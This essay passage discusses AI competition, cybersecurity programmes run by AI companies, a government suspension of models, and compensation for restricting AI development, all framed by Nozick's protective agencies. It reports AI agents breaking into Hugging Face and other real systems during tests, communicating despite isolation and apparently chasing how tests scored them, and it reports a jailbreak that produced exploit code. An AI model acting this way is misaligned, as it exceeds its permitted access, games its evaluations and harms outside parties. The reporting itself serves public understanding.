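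The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests, but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can prepare for public questions, so secret tests may better indicate how a model would handle a new problem.

The table shows what these lags would mean if they stayed the same while progress became ten times as fast.

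| Source | Open-weight model and field | Lag | Normal progress the lag would then contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general capability | 93 days | About 2.5 years |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general capability | 177 days | Almost 5 years |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | 5–6 years |

On these assumptions, people who defended themselves with open-weight models would face attackers whose AI was several years ahead, in today's terms. The leader's closest rival would probably be in a much better position. But all of these lags start from a closed model's public release, and as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

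### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. A model receives a research problem, designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Another AI, the same one for every model, writes the code and runs the experiments. The test has eight tasks, which 24 human experts also attempted. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

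This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. On the new trend, a company whose models are three months ahead gets twice as much from the same chips as its follower, rather than the 16 percent more it would get on the old trend. For now, though, anyone can rent Opus 5.5, including the follower.

The models' final scores on the same tasks grew more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. By this measure, a three-month lead means a score about 15 percent higher. The two measures can differ so much because extra computing power adds little towards the end of a project, so a slightly better result counts as a large saving in computing power. Which measure matters more depends on whether a shortage of computing power limits research.

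Research also involves more than choosing experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a new training method, and compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. If AI can't yet do this step well, people still limit the speed of research, and a three-month lead should remain closer to three months of progress than to thirty.

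The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects this limit to disappear soon. In its November 2026 forecast, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company. If they are right, research could accelerate while the leading companies are still only months apart. The size of the resulting lead would also depend on how much faster research gets and on what the follower can rent or copy.

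### What a widening gap would look like

A steady time lag is poor evidence that the gap in ability isn't widening. In the example, the follower stays exactly three months behind while the leader's lead in ability becomes ten times as large. The warning sign would be a growing difference between the two companies' abilities when both are measured on the same day.

One way to check for this is to measure the gap in points on Epoch AI's index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind, which Epoch AI found was equivalent to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag were still four months a year later but equivalent to 20 or 30 points, the gap would have widened a lot. Closed models can be compared in the same way. The record that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November was 8 points above Google's score in October. If that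 lead kept growing over several generations of models, it would support Cotra's prediction.

A public index can't detect a leader that has stopped releasing its best models. The evidence would then be inside the company, such as increasingly long delays before release or a speedup in research that no rival could match. Outsiders would need the company's cooperation, or an auditor with access, to see it. They may also need better tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, even in models that anyone can use.

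## AI and technology firms as protectors of states and societies

Technology companies already defend governments, even in wartime. Hours before Russian missiles struck Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Microsoft detected a cyberattack on Ukraine. It warned the government and updated its antivirus software within three hours to block the malicious code. It later helped Ukraine move government data to other countries, where missiles could not destroy it. SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service in Ukraine within days of the invasion, and Ukraine's army came to depend on it.

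The companies also decided how far their help would go. In September 2022, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. Nozick's agencies would also be wary of joining their clients' fights, but those clients could switch to another agency, whereas Ukraine had no comparable satellite network to use instead.

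The security expert Bruce Schneier described a milder kind of dependence in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism* (2012). He compared computer users to medieval peasants who pledged themselves to a lord. A company such as Apple or Google protects its users' data and devices from criminals, and in return users trust the company and give up most of their control over how it protects them. Schneier wanted governments to impose duties on these companies. Users could still choose between several companies, though switching could mean moving years of email and photographs.

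### How Anthropic chose whom to defend

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to release it generally. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

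The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in a program that many applications use to play video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose these organisations mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

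This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it let one company decide whose software came first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes the original project as giving "differential access" to a few major technology companies. A small hospital with unusual software would not meet a test based on 100 million people, although an attack could be just as deadly for its patients. *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, from the trade publication ERP Today, also points to a commercial motive. It calls the project Anthropic's "most concrete enterprise moat", meaning a barrier against competitors, and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

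Anthropic said it set the limits because criminals and hostile states could use the same model to attack. In June it said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that did. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders had little time.

These are good reasons to restrict the model, but they don't show that Anthropic should choose who gets it. A government could have drawn up the list instead, although governments also keep some flaws secret so that their own spies can use them. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. In October, however, it moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of another of its own programmes.

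### From a few partners to power grids

Anthropic found a partial way around the problem of choosing clients. The greatest danger comes from people who can instruct the model directly, so in August the company began working with security firms to put Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside their products. A hospital could use such a product to get a suggested repair but could not ask the model for an attack. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this greatly reduces the risk of misuse. If so, Anthropic can protect many more organisations without vetting each one, though it still decides which firms may build the products.

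On 27 August, more than 100 companies and organisations signed an open letter calling for a worldwide effort to improve digital defences. *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard and Visa among the signatories. They warned that attacks using AI would become far more common within months. They asked AI companies to provide models, money and practical help, and governments to pay for the defence of essential services that could not afford their own.

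The text, which OpenAI published as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, also contains the line "no single company should control the future". Many of the signatories sell the remedy they proposed. CPO Magazine quotes a critic who thought they should spend their own money before asking taxpayers to fund more security products. The critic also wanted governments to pay for basic measures first, such as keeping backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet.

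Anthropic launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October. As one part of it, Anthropic gives its models, engineers and research to 11 companies that already protect or equip power grids, water systems and transport networks, including CrowdStrike, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for the computing, and that it was unclear how the companies would test repairs without disrupting the utilities. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic had by then separately offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states.

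The other part is a free service that scans open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse. It sends its findings to the code's maintainers before any human has checked them, so some will be wrong. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, notes that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000. That may be fair for a free service, but users get far less protection than they would from a policy that promises to recover their losses.

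### What OpenAI and Google offer

OpenAI also offers such protection through its Daybreak programme, which lets verified defenders use its ordinary models for common security work and gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in early September, about ten times the number of organisations in Glasswing in June. The figures are not quite comparable, because many of Daybreak's users may have only the ordinary models.

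A week after the open letter, OpenAI also committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. It intends water systems, electricity operators, local governments and small banks to use the access within about six months. This partly answers the critic who wanted the signatories to contribute their own resources. But OpenAI mostly promised the use of its own products, and a water company that has rebuilt its defences around them may find it hard to stop using them when the subsidy ends.

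Google started its Fairwind Program in September. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) describes it as limited to governments and trusted partners. In late October, Google gave members first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which it said beat rival models at finding, exploiting and fixing flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Less than two weeks later, it opened the model to paying developers and businesses. *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* (Telecompaper) reports that Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators also get early access to a cybersecurity version of Carbon.

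If Google's comparison is accurate, Anthropic's head start lasted less than seven months. These companies also don't require customers to avoid their rivals. Google has been a partner in Glasswing from the beginning, so it uses a rival's model to defend its own software while selling protection to others. For now, organisations that at least one company approves can often choose between protectors or use several.

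### Whether digital protection favours one provider

Some digital protection is relative, like the policies that Nozick's agencies sell. In an invented example, a program has 100 serious flaws. An older AI model can find 60 of them, and a newer one can find the same 60 plus 30 more. The table shows how many flaws attackers can still find after the defender repairs all those its own model found.

| | Attackers have the older model | Attackers have the newer model |
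|---|---|---|
| **Defender has no model** | 60 | 90 |
| **Defender has the older model** | 0 | 30 |
| **Defender has the newer model** | 0 | 0 |

The older model protects the defender completely until attackers get the newer one. After that, the older model works as well as before but leaves 30 flaws open to attack. A defender therefore needs a model about as good as the attackers' and enough time to use it. If the program's maintainers can repair five flaws a month, they need the newer model six months before attackers get it. If they can repair only three a month, a six-month lead will still leave 12 flaws for attackers to find.

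Slow repairs have been a problem. In June, Anthropic said that checking and repairing flaws had become harder than finding them. Anthropic (2026) admitted in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. A better model is of limited use to a defender who already has more flaws than their staff can repair.

Digital protection also differs from Nozick's market because a client's safety depends on how its provider compares with attackers rather than with rival providers. Nozick's weaker agency loses clients because the stronger one enforces its verdicts against them. A bank that relies on Google's model becomes less safe when criminals get a better model, but not when the bank next door hires Anthropic, since Anthropic does not attack Google's clients. The threat from criminals pushes buyers away from weak models, but towards a single provider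 only if that provider is far ahead, which is the situation Cotra fears.

Buyers can also combine models that are about equally good. Suppose two models each find 80 of the 100 flaws, and what one misses is unrelated to what the other misses. Together they should find about 96. A defender would then have a reason to hire both companies, whereas two protective agencies with opposite verdicts would obstruct each other.

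Other digital protection is shared. When the maintainers of a program repair a flaw, every user who installs the update is safer, whoever paid to find the flaw. If one bank pays for a scan of software that 1,000 organisations use, the other 999 benefit without becoming anyone's clients. By contrast, people in Sicily who bought protection from the mafia made their neighbours less safe.

Shared protection therefore doesn't produce Nozick's spiral. Its usual problem is that each user can wait for somebody else to pay, which helps explain why many open-source projects have so little money for security. It does resemble a natural monopoly in one way, because a company that scans a widely used program can help everyone who uses the program for the price of one scan, and a second company's scan may add little. But maintainers can accept the second company's findings and keep using the first company's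 service, and they will want to if the companies' models miss different flaws.

Proving software secure might offer a stronger kind of shared protection and make the latest model less important. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*, reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security guarantees for code that the messaging app Signal uses. A proof covers only the properties it states, and the surrounding system may still have flaws, but a better model doesn't help attackers break what has been proved. The more software people can prove secure, the less they need a protector that always has the latest model.

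Power stations and waterworks will benefit from this more slowly. Operators often can't shut down their control systems to install repairs, so known flaws can remain for years. In the meantime, they need someone who can watch for attacks and keep up with the attackers. So the pressure to hire the best provider is probably strongest where failure would do the most harm.

A provider that scans much of the world's software learns about flaws before anyone has repaired them, and that knowledge would be useful to an attacker. A company could therefore come to dominate shared protection without anyone fearing it, and also gain an advantage in force, even if it had not sought one.

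### Judging users and shutting them out

AI companies judge their users, though not in the way that Nozick's agencies judge disputes. Anthropic's public models run alongside *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some probably innocent requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Nozick's agencies face a similar trade-off when they choose a trial procedure. A blocked request does far less damage than a wrongful punishment, but it can stop a defender from examining their own software.

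Security professionals can ask Anthropic to relax these limits by applying for one of three levels of access, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anthropic therefore both sets the limits and decides who is exempt from them.

The heaviest penalty an AI company can impose is to cut someone off from its models. Anthropic's *Security* page lists a September report on malicious operations that its staff detected and disrupted over eight months. Someone who loses access to Claude can try another company's model or run an open-weight one. AI companies can't arrest attackers or make them pay damages, and the August letter leaves it to governments to "impose costs on attackers".

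### The government switches off a model

In June 2026, a dispute over two models tested whether an AI company or the state had the final say. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including US residents and its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its older models remained available.

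The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a partner in Glasswing, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the order did not specify the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without being jailbroken. It said that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

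Anthropic's own tests later supported part of this objection. The company found that eight other models could write the same demonstration, including one from the Chinese Kimi series, which an American order to Anthropic could not restrict. The government's testing centre agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more innocent requests. On 26 June, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The group consisted of over 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

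Anthropic also promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, share information about misuse, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Under the proposed scale, severity depends on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale might make government decisions less arbitrary, though the companies that write it would have some influence over how officials judge their smaller rivals.

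By Nozick's first mark of a state, the US government held final power in this case. The government decided who could use the models, and Anthropic complied within hours although it thought the decision was wrong. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Bove points out that investors also had to consider that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again.

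The government could do this, and exclude Anthropic from federal contracts in February, partly because people had other models to use. If only Anthropic's models could have adequately defended banks and utilities, the company could have asked for much more in return for its cooperation.

Other countries were in a weaker position. Some of the organisations Anthropic had promised to protect were abroad, and their access to Mythos 5 depended on a government they had not elected. After the US government approved a group of US organisations, the company had to negotiate further before it could restore the model to its international partners. A foreign government that relies on an American company for protection may not gain much by switching to another if Washington can give that company the same order. It would have to find a protector outside the US or keep a model it can run itself.

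### Protectors that broke into other people's systems

A model that can find flaws for a defender can also use them against somebody else. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it could have acted sooner to prevent the intrusion. The admission came the day before the open letter on cyber defence appeared.

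Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners use to protect their software, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

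Neither company was an outlaw agency in Nozick's sense, since nobody seems to have ordered the attacks. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants were in danger from guards whose lord chose to rob them, whereas here the guards attacked outsiders without instructions. To judge how safe a protector is, a client therefore needs to know whether its managers are honest and also whether they can control what they have built, which most clients have no way to check.

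Outside bodies can help with this. METR could examine OpenAI's agents independently, while Anthropic studied its own models in its September assessment. Governments can also go to court, as California did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported the suit that month in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court that OpenAI does not control can now decide whether the company was at fault, whereas in Nozick's stateless territory, the victims of a dominant agency's guards would have to complain to the agency itself.

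## Restricting independent AI development and compensating those restricted

California can sue OpenAI because OpenAI is a large company with offices in the state. A start-up that rents its computers, or a country that refuses to sign a treaty, is harder to control. Nozick's dominant agency had a similar problem with independents, who enforce their own rights. He thought it could forbid their risky methods of enforcement, provided that its clients compensated them for the resulting disadvantage.

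Applying Nozick's principle of compensation to AI is an analogy. People who propose limits on AI development usually argue from public safety and don't ask what the principle would require. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to support the view that free societies may limit technologies with catastrophic misuses, but it doesn't discuss the principle. The dangers and restrictions in the table come from the debate about AI, and only the label "independent" comes from Nozick.

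| Independent | Danger to others | Who might forbid it | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small company training a powerful model | It loses control of the model or lets someone steal it | Its own government | The model and any business built on it |
| A publisher of open-weight models | Strangers remove the safeguards and misuse the model | Its government, or the companies that host models | The release, and for users a model that nobody can switch off |
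| A country outside a treaty | It builds an AI that nobody can control | The treaty's members | Advanced chips and control over its own AI policy |

Nozick allowed people to stop a danger that was already under way, but not one that depended on someone making a further decision to do wrong. A company that trains a model it may be unable to control has already taken the dangerous step, like the independent who punishes people based on tea leaves. An open-weight model does harm mainly if someone else later decides to misuse it. Nozick's distinction therefore supports a ban on reckless training better than a ban on publishing weights. But a publisher can't recall the weights after the first crime, so waiting until someone misuses them is riskier than waiting in most of Nozick's cases.

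### Treaties that reward only their members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty led by the United States and China. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs). American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training above 10²² operations.

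These limits are strict. *An International Agreement* lists DeepSeek-R1 among the models already above the higher limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the higher limit, and even there it would have required safety plans and reasonable care instead of banning anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses the bill at length. The treaty would hardly affect hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. Anyone with more chips than that would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

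The draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Members could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. Nozick would not allow an attack on a country merely for growing stronger, so the case for using force depends heavily on this presumption. Scher and colleagues defend it on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. If they are right, a developer could create a superintelligence by accident, and the dangerous step is starting to train.

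Countries that join the agreement could keep making and buying AI chips and running existing models. Others could normally buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them, which Scher and colleagues describe as an incentive to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar agreement, under which a country could not get the most advanced chips until it complied. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also considers a more generous approach, in which leading countries share AI resources and technology with those that are behind.

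The benefits these treaties offer are not quite compensation in Nozick's sense. His agency owes protection to independents because they have not joined and can no longer defend themselves, whereas the treaties offer benefits to countries that join. Most of the treaties leave a country that refuses worse off than if there were no treaty. The draft by Scher and colleagues makes one concession to outsiders, who could still rent monitored chips inside member countries. But it does not entitle members to use each other's models, so a poor country could join and still have no good model to run.

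Scher and colleagues come closer to compensation when they discuss researchers. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other countries worried that its nuclear scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept them in peaceful work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $500,000 a year to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion a year. Nozick's principle might not require these payments, because most of the researchers could make a good living in other ways. But the payments would give them less reason to take their knowledge to a country outside the treaty.

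### Asking permission to release a model

Requiring a licence is milder than a ban because developers may go ahead once they have permission. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that the United States has drifted into something like licensing without passing a law. Officials told OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models and stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing. The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and Leicht thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking first.

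Nozick's agency might have to compensate an independent for delaying a justified punishment. Under the American arrangement, a developer gets no compensation if officials take four weeks to decide that its model is safe. The wait may not matter to a company with other products on sale, but it could ruin one that borrowed money to train its only model.

Open-weight publishers have a harder time satisfying officials. Leicht points out that the government accepted Anthropic's Fable 5 because of its classifiers, and that anyone with a model's weights can remove such safeguards. Leicht expects officials to discourage open-weight models indirectly, by tightening government purchasing rules and pressuring the companies that host models. A publisher might then find that nobody will host its model, yet have no formal ban to challenge in court and nobody obvious to ask for compensation. Leicht suggests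 research into removing dangerous abilities so thoroughly that users can't easily train them back in. If that works, it would be better than compensation, because the publisher could release the model.

### Compliance in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license private bodies, which would write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer could choose whether to seek a certificate. If it got one, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could no longer sue it in *tort*, the part of the law that lets victims claim damages for injuries and lost property. The developer would remain liable for other harms, such as those caused by a model that escaped during testing.

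A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could also withdraw protection from a developer that broke the standards. If the private body was negligent, the commission could cancel its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. Ball hopes this will stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, since a disaster caused by one could leave them all without protection.

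Ball wants several of these bodies to compete. Ball argued in an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *On Private Governance*, that private bodies can safely experiment with rules because they have no right to imprison anyone. But the commission would still decide who may issue certificates, so these private regulators would compete under one public authority.

The proposal forbids nothing, so it restricts independent developers less than Nozick's scheme does. A developer that dislikes every private body can operate without certification and defend itself in court. This option may be worth less to a small company. Suppose certification costs $3 million a year. A large developer that expects to lose $20 million a year in misuse lawsuits will pay for it, while a start-up that expects to lose $1 million will not. But one very large claim could still bankrupt the start-up, and its customers may prefer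 a certified rival.

Open-weight publishers might need the protection most. Ball thinks courts would tend to hold them liable no matter how careful they were, because a lawyer could always argue that a closed model would have been safer. For the same reason, they may find the standards hardest to meet, unless one of the private bodies writes separate ones for them, as Ball suggests.

By Nozick's principle, the developer's reward also comes from the wrong people. He wanted those who become safer to pay, but here the victims of misuse provide the reward by giving up a claim against the company most able to compensate them. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate victims badly anyway, since only about half of the money reaches them. An American fund for people injured by vaccines delivers an estimated 85 percent. A similar fund could improve Ball's proposal by paying victims while certified developers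 stay protected from lawsuits, though he does not suggest one. He does suggest that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those that cause less than $500 million in damage.

### Why state laws burden the largest developers

In Nozick's story, the strongest agency restricts the few people outside it, whereas American state laws on frontier AI mostly restrict the strongest companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same revenue threshold for its strictest duties. It also requires safety frameworks, but it allows 15 days for most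 incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who wrote before any of these laws took effect, explain why a legislature might target large companies. Only five to ten companies in the United States build frontier systems, so officials can keep track of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan give $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development as an example of a threshold. A high threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which would otherwise push the industry towards a few large companies. A spending threshold also goes out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power. In September 2024, shortly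 before the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding and mathematics than many larger ones but almost certainly would not have been covered by the bill.

New dangers also tend to appear first in the largest companies' models. Ball estimates that an expensive ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year, so duties on those companies give everyone else some warning of what small developers will soon be able to do. The warning helps only if people use the time to prepare. A small company that copies a dangerous ability cheaply could stay below every threshold and remain unrestricted.

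The table compares these measures by what they offer in return.

| Measure | What those it restricts receive | Who bears the remaining cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Members keep their chips and existing models | Countries that stay out, and companies that want to train larger models |
| Informal delays to US releases | Nothing | The developer |
| Ball's certification | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | Victims who can no longer sue the developer |
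| New York, California and Illinois laws | Nothing | Large developers |

Nozick's principle probably doesn't entitle companies to compensation for the state laws. A company that has to write reports and allow audits can still sell its models, so it is hardly at a disadvantage compared with normal business.

### Whether a ban would count as taking property

AEI, an American think tank, pointed out that early calls to pause AI development included almost no legal analysis. One legal question is whether the US government would have to compensate developers for a pause, since the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution bars it from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

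The courts distinguish taking property from restricting its use. The Supreme Court, as quoted in Hodges and La Fetra's *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2025), said the essential question is whether the government has physically taken property for itself or someone else, or has only limited what the owner may do with it. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI companies, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called this an obvious confiscation that would require payment. Scher and colleagues note that the government could also take AI chips to bring them into monitored facilities, if it paid for them. Their treaty would not usually require taking the chips, since owners could keep them and use them remotely.

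A ban on training or releasing a model is a restriction on use, so the developer would have a weaker claim. Courts usually judge such cases by the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case about a railway company that wanted to build an office tower above its New York station. They consider how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of action the government took. In *TakeTok*, Marien (2025) applies the test to the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and argues that the government owes no compensation for banning foreign web services.

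An American developer might do somewhat better. A company that spent $1 billion on a model it is forbidden to release has lost a lot. But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have warned that AI could be catastrophic, so a court might doubt that they could have expected to escape regulation. A ban that protects the public from a serious danger is also easier to defend than one that only helps a competitor.

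Developers could have a stronger claim to compensation if the government forced them to share information or models. Lawfare reports that xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without payment. An order to let a rival use a model for free would raise a similar question.

Constitutional law and Nozick's principle could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about compensation. If the government seized a rich company's chips, it would owe the market price, even if the loss barely affected the company. If the government banned a start-up's only product, it might owe nothing, although the start-up would have a claim under Nozick's principle if its owners had no other way to make a living.

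### What a safer model would leave unpaid

A hypothetical small company expects to earn $10 million a year from an open-weight model. The government forbids the release because criminals could use the model to attack power stations. The company can earn only $2 million from its other work. The government then arranges free access to a larger developer's safer model, which the company can use to rebuild its product and earn $6 million.

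Full compensation would have to cover the remaining loss of $4 million a year. Nozick's principle requires less, because it compares the company's position with a normal one. If similar companies that never built a dangerous model earn $7 million, the remaining disadvantage is $1 million, down from $5 million without access to the safer model. If $5 million is normal, nobody owes the company anything more. Nozick gives no rule for choosing between these baselines, and the company would prefer the higher one and the government the lower.

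The people the ban protects should pay. If 50 million households depend on the power stations, $1 million comes to two cents each, which is easy to collect through taxes. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock similarly want taxpayers to cover a different expense, the government's preparations for regulating AI, so that companies carry almost none of the burden.

The larger developer also gains, because some of the small company's customers will switch to it, bringing in, say, an extra $3 million a year. Nozick's principle doesn't clearly cover that gain, since it comes from weaker competition rather than greater safety. But there is a good case for making the larger developer pay first, because otherwise it could profit from every ban it persuaded the government to adopt.

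The calculation leaves out the people who would have used the open-weight model. A hospital could have run that model on its own machines for as long as it liked. With the safer model, the hospital depends on a company that can raise the price and a government that can order the company to stop serving it. Childs complained that Nozick's independents would receive the services of the agency they wanted to avoid, and the hospital could make a similar complaint about having to rely on the company.

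### Losses that money cannot cover

The usual alternative to a ban is to let people act and make them pay for any harm. This can't work if the harm is catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, a developer would owe $80 billion for taking the risk. And after an extinction, nobody would be left to receive a payment. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Even people who think that figure is far too high have a reason to prefer prevention.

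Nozick's principle requires the public to compensate only those whom a prohibition puts at a real disadvantage. His roulette player is owed nothing because he can go on living a normal life. A company forbidden to build superintelligence is probably in the same position, since hardly anyone builds it. Ordinary uses of AI are more like driving. A country that can't get chips to run its hospitals or translate its schoolbooks is at a real disadvantage, so the principle would entitle it to compensation from the treaty's members even if it had refused to join the treaty.

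For some countries, the main loss would be their independence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would start as the only members of the council that governs the treaty, and each could veto its decisions. Other countries could recommend amendments. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips. Cheap medicines and shared models might make up for lost growth, but they wouldn't give such a country any say over when the restrictions end. A seat on the council would give it some say, though each new member with a veto would make decisions harder.

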